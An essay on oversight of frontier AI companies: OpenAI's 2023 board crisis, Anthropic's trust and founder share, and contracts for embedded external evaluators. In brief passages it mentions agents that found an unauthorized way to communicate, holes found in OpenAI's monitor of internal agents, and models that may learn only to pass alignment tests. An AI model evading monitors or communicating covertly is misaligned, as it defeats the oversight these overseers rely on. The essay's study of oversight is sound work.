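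The board could repeal its own approval rule by a simple vote, perhaps in the same meeting at which it approved a dismissal. It would be harder for the board to cancel a signed employment contract or take back money the company had already paid into a separate trust. These protections are therefore stronger, although contracts expire and a trust that pays salaries does not guarantee access to models or computing power. Putting the approval rule in the company's charter would also make it harder to repeal, because under Delaware law an amendment generally needs the shareholders' votes as well as the board's, though how much protection this adds depends on who holds the votes.

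## Who chooses the overseers, and can a company charter make them independent?

At most companies, ordinary shareholders elect the directors. Anthropic and OpenAI have each given the power to choose most or all of their directors to a separate body that is meant to consider more than profit. The directors' independence depends on who picks that body's members and who can take away its power.

### Elections and Senate confirmation

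Members of Congress do not need a security clearance to see classified information. Being elected makes them eligible, although the executive branch still has a say in what each of them needs to know. Only the voters or two-thirds of a member's own chamber can remove a member, so no agency can dismiss one.

Party leaders can take away a committee seat much more easily. The Speaker appoints the members of the House intelligence committee, and in January 2023 Kevin McCarthy refused to reappoint two Democrats, Adam Schiff and Eric Swalwell. Two years later Mike Johnson replaced the committee's Republican chair, Mike Turner. Turner said Johnson had cited "concerns from Mar-a-Lago", Donald Trump's home in Florida, but Johnson denied that the decision was Trump's. Either way, a chair who wants to keep the job has a reason not to embarrass a president of the same party. The Senate committee is a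 little better protected, because the majority party gets only one more seat than the minority, however large its majority in the full Senate.

Roughly half of the more than 70 federal inspectors general need Senate confirmation. The president nominates them and must by law choose them "without regard to political affiliation" and on the basis of skills such as auditing and investigation. Agency heads choose most of the others. The director of the National Security Agency picked that agency's inspector general until 2014, when Congress made the post subject to Senate confirmation too.

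The confirmation process can also leave a post empty. David Buckley, who investigated the CIA's search of Senate computers, resigned as the agency's inspector general in January 2015. The CIA did not have another confirmed inspector general until June 2021, because nominees stalled or withdrew. A president who fires an inspector general, as Trump did in 2025, also nominates the replacement.

Congressional staff depend on the executive branch more directly because they need clearances, and in 1988 the Supreme Court described control over clearances as part of the president's power as commander in chief. Although an administration cannot dismiss a senator, it could therefore try to refuse clearance to the expert who reads the files for them. Even so, an agency rarely chooses its own examiner, and two branches of government have to agree on appointments to the most important posts.

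### How a company normally chooses its directors

In an ordinary company, shareholders elect the directors, usually from a list that the existing board has drawn up. The directors hire the chief executive and can fire them. Investors in a startup typically bargain for board seats. Fan and Nguyen (2025) explain in *Novel Corporate Governance Structures* that venture capital firms often hold most of a startup's votes and can use the board to influence its budget, senior appointments and any decision about selling the company.

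Directors chosen this way may be quite independent of the chief executive. But the people who chose them want a return on their money, so they have more reason to object to waste than to a profitable risk that falls mainly on strangers.

OpenAI and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations, a form that Delaware introduced in 2013. Their directors must balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company materially affects, and a public benefit named in the charter. Anthropic's is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. The form lets directors put safety ahead of profit without breaching their duty to shareholders. It does not require them to do so or change who elects them, so both companies supplemented it.

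### Five days at OpenAI

OpenAI started in 2015 as a nonprofit. In 2019 it created a for-profit subsidiary to raise money and capped what investors could earn. The nonprofit's directors controlled the subsidiary and chose their own successors. No investor got a seat on the board, including Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion and supplied OpenAI's computing power.

Three of OpenAI's nine directors left during 2023, and the *New York Times* reported that the rest could not agree on replacements. By November there were six directors, so a majority took four votes. Three of them worked at OpenAI: Sam Altman, the chief executive; Greg Brockman, the president and chair; and Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist. The other three were Adam D'Angelo, who ran the website Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University.

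On Friday, November 17, Sutskever and the three outsiders dismissed Altman. OpenAI said in a statement that he had not been "consistently candid" with the board, but gave no examples. The directors also removed Brockman as chair but wanted to keep him as president. He quit the same day. The board made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive. Brockman said she was the only manager who had known in advance. Microsoft learned of the dismissal shortly before the public did.

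By Saturday, investors and employees were pressing for Altman's return, and sources told reporters that the board was open to it. The talks failed, and on Sunday the directors appointed a new interim chief executive, Emmett Shear, who had run the streaming service Twitch.

On Monday Microsoft announced that Altman and Brockman would join it to lead a new research lab. Nearly 670 of OpenAI's 700 employees, by Fan and Nguyen's count, signed a letter threatening to follow them unless the board reinstated both men and resigned. Microsoft had assured the employees it had jobs for all of them. Murati signed, as did Sutskever, who had voted for the dismissal three days earlier and now said he regretted it.

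OpenAI announced an agreement late on Tuesday, and Altman was chief executive again on Wednesday. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. D'Angelo stayed, and Bret Taylor, a former chair of Twitter, joined him along with Larry Summers, a former Treasury secretary. Altman did not get his board seat back at first, and he accepted an investigation by outside lawyers. The lawyers concluded in March 2024 that the directors had acted within their discretion but that Altman's conduct had not required his removal. He then rejoined the board.

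### Why did the board lose?

The directors prepared badly. They had a 52-page memo from Sutskever about Altman's conduct, but they didn't show this evidence to the staff or Microsoft. Even Shear reportedly said he would leave unless they documented their reasons. Sutskever testified in 2025 that the process had been rushed because the board was inexperienced. If inexperience was the main cause, the same charter might have worked with more experienced directors.

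The employees also had money at stake, because an investment firm was arranging to buy some of their shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. Few people expected the sale to go ahead after Altman's departure. Microsoft could give the employees jobs and the computers to continue their work. So the directors legally controlled OpenAI but could not stop nearly all its staff from leaving. CIA officers who resented the Church Committee could resign too, but no rival agency was ready to hire the whole staff.

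Microsoft's offer made the employees' threat credible, but the directors were reportedly already considering Altman's return on Saturday, two days before Microsoft announced its new lab.

Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter of Harvard Law School blame the design. They argue that directors who guard a mission against investors can end up harming both, according to *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, 2026). Fried says the directors got the opposite of what they wanted, because Altman is still there and the directors and leading researchers who worried most about safety have gone. He does not say that the directors were wrong about Altman. No one could remove the directors, so they had little need to find out beforehand whether anyone would support them.

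Roberto Tallarita, also of Harvard Law School, doubts that any such structure can restrain the profit motive. As Caputo summarizes his view, safety teams will not last unless a power built into the company's basic structure can counterbalance the chief executive. OpenAI fits this view awkwardly because its directors had that power and used it.

The charter held up. No court or investor overruled the directors, and three of them left by agreement, in return for concessions that included the investigation and Altman's temporary exclusion from the board. Most plausibly, better preparation might have won them better terms, and perhaps a different chief executive, but no charter wording could have made 670 people stay.

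### What two attorneys general required

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed a restructuring that would have ended the nonprofit's control. State attorneys general supervise charities. The attorneys general of California, where OpenAI is based, and Delaware, where it is incorporated, could have gone to court to protect the nonprofit's assets and purpose. After talks with both, OpenAI said in May 2025 that the nonprofit would stay in control.

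The restructuring took effect in October 2025. The for-profit business became a public benefit corporation. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of its shares and the power to appoint and remove all its directors. Microsoft got about 27%. In return for not objecting, the attorneys general obtained several commitments:

- On questions of safety and security, the company's directors must consider only the mission and may not weigh the shareholders' financial interests.
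- The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the Foundation. It can require safeguards and can halt the release of a model.
- The committee's chair may not be a director of the company, but can attend its board meetings and receive the same information as its directors.
- Within a year, at least two of the Foundation's directors, including that chair, had to be people who did not sit on the company's board.
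- OpenAI must give the attorneys general notice of significant changes to its governance.

The first commitment goes further than the law on public benefit corporations, which only requires directors to balance competing interests. The second gives a small group a veto that no congressional committee has over a covert operation.

OpenAI created the committee in May 2024 with Altman as a member. He left that September, and Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, became its chair. In November 2025 Kolter declined to tell the Associated Press whether the committee had ever halted a release or demanded changes to one, because its proceedings are confidential. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the committee has never needed its veto or is reluctant to use it. A veto over releases also comes too late to stop dangers that arise during testing, such as the Hugging Face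 breach.

Fried told Gioino that the new directors are not "really constrained any more than the directors were constrained in 2023". He also said that Altman had selected the board, which is an exaggeration because D'Angelo, who had voted to dismiss Altman, was still a director when the restructuring closed. But nearly every director of the Foundation also sits on the company's board, so for most of them, using the Foundation's power to dismiss the company's directors could mean dismissing themselves.

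### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic designed its arrangement before OpenAI's crisis. In 2023 it created a class of stock, Class T, and gave it to a new trust with five trustees. The stock pays no dividends and has no vote on ordinary matters, but it lets the trust elect and remove some of the directors. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), written by the company's outside lawyers, describes the original plan, in which the trust would elect one of five directors at first, then two, then three. The board now has seven seats, and the trust elects four.

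Anthropic's board chose the first trustees after a search of about a year. Since then the trustees have chosen each other by majority vote. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that they serve one-year terms, which they can renew indefinitely, and that they must notify the board's nominating committee before they appoint anyone. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and a co-founder, sits on that committee. Stock exchange rules normally require the committee's members to be independent directors, but they exempt companies that a single holder controls, and Anthropic used the exemption, according to *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters story on KSL. Amodei can hear about a candidate early and object, but she has no veto.

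A one-year term seems to give trustees little security compared with the Comptroller General's fifteen years, but fellow trustees decide on renewal, not managers as in an ordinary job. A trustee can therefore stay for years despite annoying Dario Amodei, the chief executive, but may be gone by the next renewal after annoying the other trustees. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* says the arrangements are also meant to keep trustees from having a financial interest in the company.

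The trustees' expertise has changed. The first five included Paul Christiano, a prominent AI safety researcher, and Jason Matheny, who ran the research organization RAND. Both had left by the spring of 2024. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, an early critique on the forum LessWrong, raised the concern that nobody with similar expertise would replace them.

*Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) lists the four trustees in October 2026, when one seat was empty: Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs a global health charity; Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former Federal Reserve chairman; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, by the blogger Mowshowitz (2026), calls the trust "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". Trustees choose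 directors and do not have to evaluate models themselves, but trustees who cannot judge a safety argument may struggle to tell which candidates can.

The trust's majority on the board has been fragile too. The trust first gained a majority in April 2026, when it appointed Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, according to Anthropic's announcement. In May, Jay Kreps, another director chosen by the trust, resigned, and the trust had not replaced him by October 7, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026). That left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders, and Dario Amodei could break a tie. The trustees could have restored their majority at any time during those roughly five months, but they didn't.

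The trustees have no authority over day-to-day management or strategy, according to the company's filing for its stock market listing (Popular AI, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*). They receive advance notice of certain actions, such as the transfer of a sufficiently capable model to someone else. They can then ask their directors to intervene, but a director owes duties to the company and does not have to obey. The trust also chose both members of the board's safety and risk committee, Narasimhan and the former White House official Chris Liddell.

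For the trust's first three years, the public could not read its rules. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a *Wall Street Journal* article, described them as still undisclosed on October 22. Four days later, Anthropic published the trust agreement as one of the 33 exhibits to its filing. Rijo's *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (2026) lists the exhibits.

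### The founders' 50.1%

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on October 26, also disclosed a counterweight to the trust. A company owned by the seven co-founders would receive a single share of a new class, Class F. The share has no claim on profits, but it carries 50.1% of the vote on general matters, including the election of the three directors whom the trust does not choose. Selling more stock does not dilute that vote. If most of the founders cannot agree on how to vote, the share's vote is split in the same proportions as the public shareholders' votes. The share disappears once the group has had fewer than three founders for 90 days.

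The stock market listing went ahead in November. The trust and the founders now choose all seven directors between them, and the investors who bought about $81 billion of shares in the public offering have almost no say. Amazon and Google own 14.6% and 13.4% of the company, but their shares carry no general vote.

A charter amendment normally needs approval from both the board and the shareholders. At Anthropic, the trust picks most of the board and the founders hold most of the shareholder vote, so neither should find it easy to rewrite the charter without the other.

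The trustees can still lose their power against their will. In the original design, a large enough supermajority of shareholders could change the trust without its consent. The LessWrong critique saw this as a sign that the trust might be powerless, especially while the size of the required majority was secret. Fried, by contrast, told Gioino that this "kill switch" makes the arrangement workable, because trustees who know that investors can remove them will not push too far.

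Since the listing, the founders seem able to overrule the trust if the employees join them, according to Mowshowitz's reading of the filing. Employees other than the founders receive their own class of stock, Class E, which has no financial value and carries a vote on only a few matters. They lose it if they go to work for a competitor.

If the trust's four directors dismissed Dario Amodei, as OpenAI's directors dismissed Altman, he could remain on the board because the founders elect three directors. Anthropic's employees would not need to threaten to resign, as OpenAI's did, because they could vote with the founders to overrule the trust. A vote would be more orderly than a weekend petition and might give the directors time to present their evidence. But if Anthropic's staff were as loyal to Amodei as OpenAI's were to Altman, the trust would probably lose.

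Anthropic's suppliers could also influence the company without holding votes, as Microsoft did at OpenAI in 2023. According to Zinner, contracts give suppliers rights over when Anthropic can draw on promised financing and what happens if it fails to pay rent on its chips. Nothing suggests that any supplier has used these rights to pressure the company.

The trust should become stronger as the founders leave. Its own share has no expiry date. When the founders' share disappears, the board will divide into three groups of directors serving staggered three-year terms, so that no one can replace the whole board at once. That could be decades away, while the industry's leading companies expect to build superhuman systems within a few years.

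### What a charter cannot do

Courts enforce the right to choose directors fairly well. If managers refused to recognize a director elected by the trust or the Foundation, the Delaware Court of Chancery could quickly decide who held the seat and order the company to comply. A charter can also fix a director's term and require a committee's consent before a release. On these points, it can give overseers what an inspector general has, plus a veto, which an inspector general lacks. But a charter, like a contract, cannot make it a crime to deceive an overseer.

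A determined owner can also get around a charter it cannot amend. When Unilever bought the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it agreed to a board of independent directors who would choose their own successors and protect the brand's social mission. In 2021 those directors announced that they would not renew the license of the company that sold Ben & Jerry's in Israel. Boycotts, lawsuits and divestment by American states followed. In 2022 Unilever overrode the directors and gave the Israeli company permanent rights to sell the brand there. Fried and Reiter count only three companies that have had guardians of this kind: Ben & Jerry's, OpenAI and Anthropic. The guardians have lost both fights so far, though three cases are too few to establish a rule.

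OpenAI's arrangement may change again. If the company's structure makes it hard to sell shares to the public at a good price, Fried would not be surprised to see OpenAI ask the attorneys general to relax the 2025 agreement.

The people who hold these powers also answer to hardly anyone outside the company. Voters can, at least in principle, remove a senator who neglects to oversee the intelligence agencies. Nobody outside the trust votes on Anthropic's trustees, and OpenAI's Foundation directors still choose their successors. The law on public benefit corporations adds little accountability. Only shareholders can sue directors for neglecting the public benefit, even if the charter names humanity as the beneficiary, and they must own at least 2% of the company if it is private.

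Anthropic's listing lowered that barrier. Shareholders in a listed company can sue if they hold shares worth $2 million, whereas 2% of a company valued at $1.5 trillion would cost $30 billion. They would still face a lenient standard, because courts accept almost any balance that informed directors without a personal interest could reasonably strike. Delaware also requires a report on the public benefit only every two years, and only to shareholders. Anthropic goes further by making its *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) public and promising one every year. The trustees write a closing commentary, but the assessment they comment on is Anthropic's own.

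Donors have not had much success in court either. Elon Musk, who helped found and fund OpenAI, sued over its turn toward profit. Former directors testified at the trial that Altman had misled them, but in May 2026 a federal jury ruled against Musk.

The attorneys general of California and Delaware are the only elected officials with a formal role in the structure of either OpenAI or Anthropic. They can take OpenAI to court if it breaks its commitments, and voters can replace them if they do not. They got that role because OpenAI started as a charity. Anthropic was never a charity, so it did not need an attorney general's approval to create its trust or give its founders 50.1% of the vote.

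## Can contracts give outside evaluators the powers they lack?

A company that needs no official's approval can bind itself by contract. In late 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each agreed to let outside evaluators work inside the company, see internal records and publish findings. If a company breaks a binding agreement, the evaluator can sue. Whether suing is worthwhile depends on what the company promised and what a court would award.

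### The September pledges and the White House accord

In September 2026 Dario Amodei proposed that every frontier AI company give a team of outside evaluators ongoing, "employee-like access". According to the passage SE Gyges quotes, the evaluators would check whether the company followed its own safety practices, report incidents, and help assess its training process as well as its finished models. Amodei called this the key step in verifying any promise to slow development, and he committed Anthropic to it without waiting for other companies. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Sam Altman made the same pledge for OpenAI on September 12.

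Both companies also made commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Anthropic's summary, the companies pledged to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators. A company could keep that pledge without letting them work in its offices or log in to its systems.

In November, OpenAI presented its first agreements with evaluators as fulfilling the accord and did not mention Altman's pledge. Mowshowitz thought OpenAI had plausibly met the accord but not the pledge, and he hoped the pilots would lead to something closer to what Altman had promised.

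An outsider would have trouble enforcing either of the September pledges. American courts normally enforce a promise only if the other side gave something in return or was harmed by relying on it, and nobody gave Altman anything for his pledge. The evaluators' rights therefore depend on the agreements they negotiated afterward.

### What the evaluators got

Anthropic announced on October 15 that it had given six METR employees internal access. They have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessment staff. Anthropic encourages its employees to talk to the METR staff as they would to colleagues working on the same risks, according to a Ukrainian news report, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026). Anthropic also uses SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as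 evaluators, and has held early talks with Hugging Face.

OpenAI announced agreements with four organizations on November 16 and gave each a subject to investigate. Apollo Research is examining whether models try to subvert their developers' control, from training through internal use. METR plans to look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a type of training that rewards a model for successful attempts at a task. METR sets its own priorities within that run. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, is reviewing the tests OpenAI uses to detect deception and similar behavior.

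Goodfire, which studies how models work internally, is helping OpenAI monitor and debug training. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz wrote that this looks a lot like contract work. He also cited a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had declined.

The table compares the main terms. The most detailed OpenAI terms come from Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

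| Term | METR at Anthropic | Evaluators at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Laptops, office space and internal tools, roughly as Anthropic's own risk staff have | Selected models, records and staff within an agreed subject; OpenAI decides on Transluce's requests for more |
| Length | Meant to be ongoing | Four months for Apollo, six weeks for Transluce |
| Staff approval | Unclear | OpenAI approves Transluce's staff and can screen for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest |
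| Payment | None for METR's November assessment, apart from free use of Anthropic's models | None for Transluce, though OpenAI covers computing costs, equipment and workspace |
| Redaction | Anthropic can require it in narrow categories set in advance | OpenAI can request removal of confidential information; for Apollo, not simply because a finding is unfavorable |
| Attestation | Unclear | Apollo needs one to publish what it knows only from talking to employees |
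| Escalation | Unclear | Transluce can go to executives and to the Safety and Security Committee |
| Termination | At Anthropic's discretion, according to SE Gyges | Pilots end on schedule; rules for ending them early are unclear |

The attestation rule limits how an evaluator can use conversations with employees, one of its best sources. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that someone switched off a monitoring system for a week. Apollo cannot publish this based on the conversation alone. It must find independent proof, such as the system's logs, or ask OpenAI to formally attest to it. If OpenAI declines, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

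There are decent reasons for such a rule, since the engineer might be mistaken and might speak more freely knowing that a casual remark won't appear in a report. But it also lets management keep an employee's account out of the report if it is willing to refuse publicly. An inspector general who interviews the same engineer doesn't need the agency to confirm the answer before reporting it to Congress.

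Transluce also agreed not to publish results about models that only OpenAI's staff can use, though it will examine at least one. This is a large restriction because Apollo Research gave risks that arise before release as its main reason for embedding evaluators. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee will receive the unredacted findings, including results about internal models that the public will not see.

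### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR has finished one large assessment at Anthropic, on how much AI is speeding up the company's own research. It ran from August 12 to October 29 and took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The team interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and AI use. The data covered unreleased models, but METR did not have unrestricted access to those models or to Anthropic's internal systems, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026).

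METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate.

The main measurement came from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. The 95% confidence interval ran from 1.5 to 2.8, and other ways of analyzing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

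When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR said the gap might exist because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. METR also guessed, with substantial uncertainty, that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

These estimates are useful because outsiders could previously only guess. But readers cannot check how METR reached them, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. A table in the report lists what METR saw but could not describe, including key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR acknowledged that the public therefore had to rely on its judgment more than would be ideal.

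METR explained that much of the removed evidence also had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organizations were unsure how to put it together. This makes the redactions more harmful, because another group of experts could have reached a different conclusion from the same evidence. Readers would lose little by trusting METR's account if the evidence had clearly supported one conclusion.

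Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic also canceled a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety research and making models more capable. It did so midway through the work, before METR had reached any conclusion. A similar outside check at OpenAI might have revealed by early 2024 that the superalignment team was not getting its promised 20%. METR could tell the public that Anthropic had canceled the check, but it could not continue it. The CIA's director can also stop an inspector general's inquiry, but at least has to explain the decision to Congress.

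METR did publish a finding that Anthropic may not have liked. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that the catastrophic risks from its models as of July 15 were low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold by then. METR had read a private version of the company's risk report and could compare it with other internal data. Someone with only the public version could hardly have made this criticism as effectively.

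On November 27 Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee on business and trade, wrote to Anthropic about the redactions, seeking the missing evidence. White (2026), the company's head for the United Kingdom and Ireland, replied a week later that Anthropic broadly agreed with METR's conclusions but could not give the committee the unredacted report or the omitted information. She accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called it a trade-off that the company continued to assess.

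An American intelligence agency has to show the congressional intelligence committees much of what it keeps from the public. Anthropic showed its evidence to six or fewer people at a nonprofit but refused to show it to an elected committee. Letting a few committee members read the evidence in confidence, as the congressional intelligence committees do, would have addressed much of the company's concern about competitors.

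### Why could Anthropic redact so much?

Anthropic's October announcement seems to contradict METR's account. According to Сизов, Anthropic said it could not veto METR's reports and could require redactions only in narrow categories, such as customer data, privileged legal communications and details of its models' design. METR could also say publicly whether it thought a redaction was justified, as long as it did not reveal what Anthropic had removed. Three weeks later, METR wrote that Anthropic had been allowed to redact any non-public information from its assessment.

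A possible explanation is that METR began the assessment two months before Anthropic announced the new terms. Another METR review, published on October 20, was clearly done under older terms. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) states that Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, though Anthropic redacted nothing. The reviewers had started before the October announcement and expected different terms in future. The November assessment probably ran under an older agreement too, but one that gave METR the right to disclose redactions.

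Broad redaction rights were normal earlier in the year. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot in which any company could withdraw for any reason and remove any non-public information about itself. METR noted a redaction only if it considered the removed material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. It sent companies a draft a week before publication to notify them, but did not ask for their approval. The October terms are better for METR than these.

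The new categories may still be open to dispute. Anthropic's stated reason for the November redactions was that the information could speed up other AI developers. An estimate of how quickly algorithms are improving is not obviously information about a model's design, so METR might be able to publish it under a strict reading of the categories, but Anthropic might read them more broadly. METR can then say it disagrees, but the text stays out of the report unless someone else has the power to decide.

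### How independent are the evaluators?

SE Gyges argues that METR cannot meaningfully check Anthropic because it has too few staff, depends on access that the company can revoke, and is too close to the people it examines. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research center that also hosts some of those employees. An accountant who had lived with or dated people at a client would normally have to stay off the audit, and SE Gyges thinks METR would have to recuse itself under such rules.

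One member of METR's team for the November assessment had discussed a job with Anthropic, received an offer and declined it. METR disclosed the conflict and had a colleague who didn't share it review that person's work. This was sensible, but the problem will recur, because few people can evaluate a frontier model and the companies want to hire most of them. The protocols in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* include conflict disclosures and cool-off periods.

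METR also acknowledged that its willingness to criticize redactions could affect its future access to companies. This worries me more than the shared offices do, because it would affect even an evaluator with no friends at the company. An evaluator that wants to be invited back has a reason to word its criticism cautiously, and nobody outside can tell whether it has done so.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, raises a different objection, which would apply even to a fully independent evaluator. Auditing works best when a company makes standard claims that auditors can verify by settled methods. Research on whether people could lose control of AI has no such methods yet. Even a good score on an alignment test may only mean that training taught the model to do well on the test. Cotra therefore wants the evidence itself to be public, so that researchers can argue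 about it and develop standards. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, similarly said that repeatable tests and evaluators' expertise matter alongside access, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

OpenAI's outside evaluators have been open about the limits they face. Transluce says its access is "not comparable to" that of an employee. OpenAI will decide whether to grant Transluce's requests for more access, and the highest body Transluce can appeal to is part of the foundation that controls OpenAI. Mowshowitz reports that former OpenAI safety researchers have found the conditions unacceptable. Before it signed, Apollo Research warned in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if evaluators lack access or resources, or if companies ignore their findings in important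 decisions.

METR and Transluce take no payment from the companies for this work, so unlike a financial auditor, they have no fee to lose by publishing bad news. Transluce will publish which requests for access OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. Apollo Research has a similar right to explain the limits on its work, which it considers an essential part of the pilot. If evaluators can describe what evidence is missing, a company at least can't pass off a partial review as a complete one.

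No outsider had previously published such an assessment after eleven weeks with Anthropic's internal data, and no law required either company to allow it. The access has led to criticism as well as reassurance. In a separate three-week exercise inside OpenAI, METR and the research group Redwood Research found vulnerabilities in the system that monitors the company's internal agents, according to Bot Mutiny. OpenAI says it has patched those that affected its working systems, but METR has not verified the fixes, as an evaluator with a right to return could have done.

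SE Gyges seems right that METR could not stop Anthropic from doing something dangerous, but wrong if the conclusion is that METR's presence adds little. An evaluator that can look but not intervene is still useful to directors, legislators and the public, provided the company can't easily end the arrangement when the findings become embarrassing. A better contract could make the arrangement harder to end.

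### Would stronger terms help?

Suppose Anthropic promised METR access for three years and could end the agreement early only for listed reasons, such as a serious leak. Anthropic could suspend anyone at METR who mishandled secrets, but would have to admit a replacement within two weeks. On paper, the fixed term would protect METR better than the notice rule protects an inspector general. If the contract also listed the records and systems METR could see without asking again, it would partly substitute for the power to compel access.

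Anthropic could still break the contract and pay for the breach. American courts usually award money and are reluctant to order two organizations to keep working together when a judge would have to supervise them. METR would also have little loss to show, because it is an unpaid evaluator.

The parties could agree in advance on the damages for a breach, which lawyers call liquidated damages. Courts enforce such a clause if the sum is a reasonable estimate of the likely harm, but not if its real purpose is to punish. METR might justify a few million dollars for wasted work and salaries, but Anthropic takes in that much within hours. A court would therefore be most likely to strike out a sum large enough to deter the company.

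Damages might do more when they are tied to attestations. A company can guarantee in a contract that a statement is true, and it breaks that guarantee if the statement is wrong, even if its managers believed it. If the OpenAI leaders who restarted testing in July 2026 had guaranteed to an evaluator that no agent had found an unauthorized way to communicate, their ignorance of the message board would not have excused the company. Managers who had to sign such a statement every three months would have good reason to ask every team first. These damages would replace part of the criminal penalty for lying, and they would also cover honest mistakes, which the criminal law does not.

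Arbitration would help most with redactions. The parties could choose a retired judge or technical expert in advance to read any disputed passage in private and decide within days whether it fitted an agreed category. Only one more person would see Anthropic's secrets, and the company would no longer make the final decision. Arbitrators can also order remedies other than money. In 1994 the California Supreme Court upheld an arbitrator's decision to give the chipmaker AMD a royalty-free license to Intel technology, a remedy that the companies' contract did not mention. An arbitrator might therefore be more willing than a judge to order a developer to restore an evaluator's access, and a court would normally enforce that order.

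Escrow, in which a neutral agent holds money or documents until some agreed event, could protect an evaluator's budget. A developer would deposit several years of funding in advance, and the agent would pay it out whatever the evaluator found. The evaluator METR might still consider this payment from the developer and refuse it. A pool funded by several developers would be easier to accept, particularly if someone other than the developers assigned the evaluators.

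Experimental evidence supports such a pool. In the Indian state of Gujarat, industrial plants used to choose and pay the private auditors who measured their pollution, and the auditors routinely reported readings just below the legal limit. Esther Duflo and three other economists worked with the state regulator to assign auditors at random to some plants, pay them from a central fund and recheck some of their readings. The auditors reported much more honestly, and the plants polluted less. Measuring smoke is easier than judging an AI model, and Gujarat's plants faced a regulator who could punish them. Still, the result suggests that it matters a good deal who picks and pays the examiner. A pool could do much of what independent selection does, as long as developers could reject individual evaluators only for security reasons or conflicts of interest.

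An evaluator may hesitate to sue a developer if it hopes to work with others. The contract could therefore give someone else the right to enforce it, such as Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust or another evaluator. Competing developers might be the most willing enforcers if they all signed one agreement and each could sue the others for shutting evaluators out. They would need to keep the evaluators' reports from revealing their secrets to each other, and they would want advice on competition law. Third-party enforcement would make the evaluator's other contractual powers more credible, though it would not add a new one.

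Termination clauses could copy the notice that a president owes Congress before firing an inspector general. If a developer ended an agreement early, it would have to send its specific reasons to the full board, and the evaluator could immediately announce the termination and publish a list of unanswered questions. An escrow agent could also hold the evaluator's unredacted draft and release it to the board's safety committee. Software customers already have agents hold a program's source code and release it if the supplier goes out of business. These triggers would place almost no burden on the company unless it ended the agreement early, so they seem the easiest to obtain. They should also cover non-renewal, or a company could wait for the agreement to expire.

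Control of money is the hardest power to replace by contract. A developer could promise not to start a training run above a certain size until an evaluator had agreed that its safeguards worked. If the developer broke the promise, the evaluator would have to go to an arbitrator while the run continued. A cloud supplier that signed the same contract could cut off the computing power, though it would lose revenue. I doubt any of the evaluators could get such a term now, when OpenAI has not even let Transluce decide which internal records it needs.

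### Crimes and outsiders

Only a legislature can make a breach of contract a crime, but the parties can arrange for a statement to fall under an existing law. If a developer agreed to send each attestation to a federal agency as well as to the evaluator, and the agency used it in its official work, a lie in it could violate the federal law on false statements. The agency would have to want the attestations, and the developer would have to accept a new risk of prosecution.

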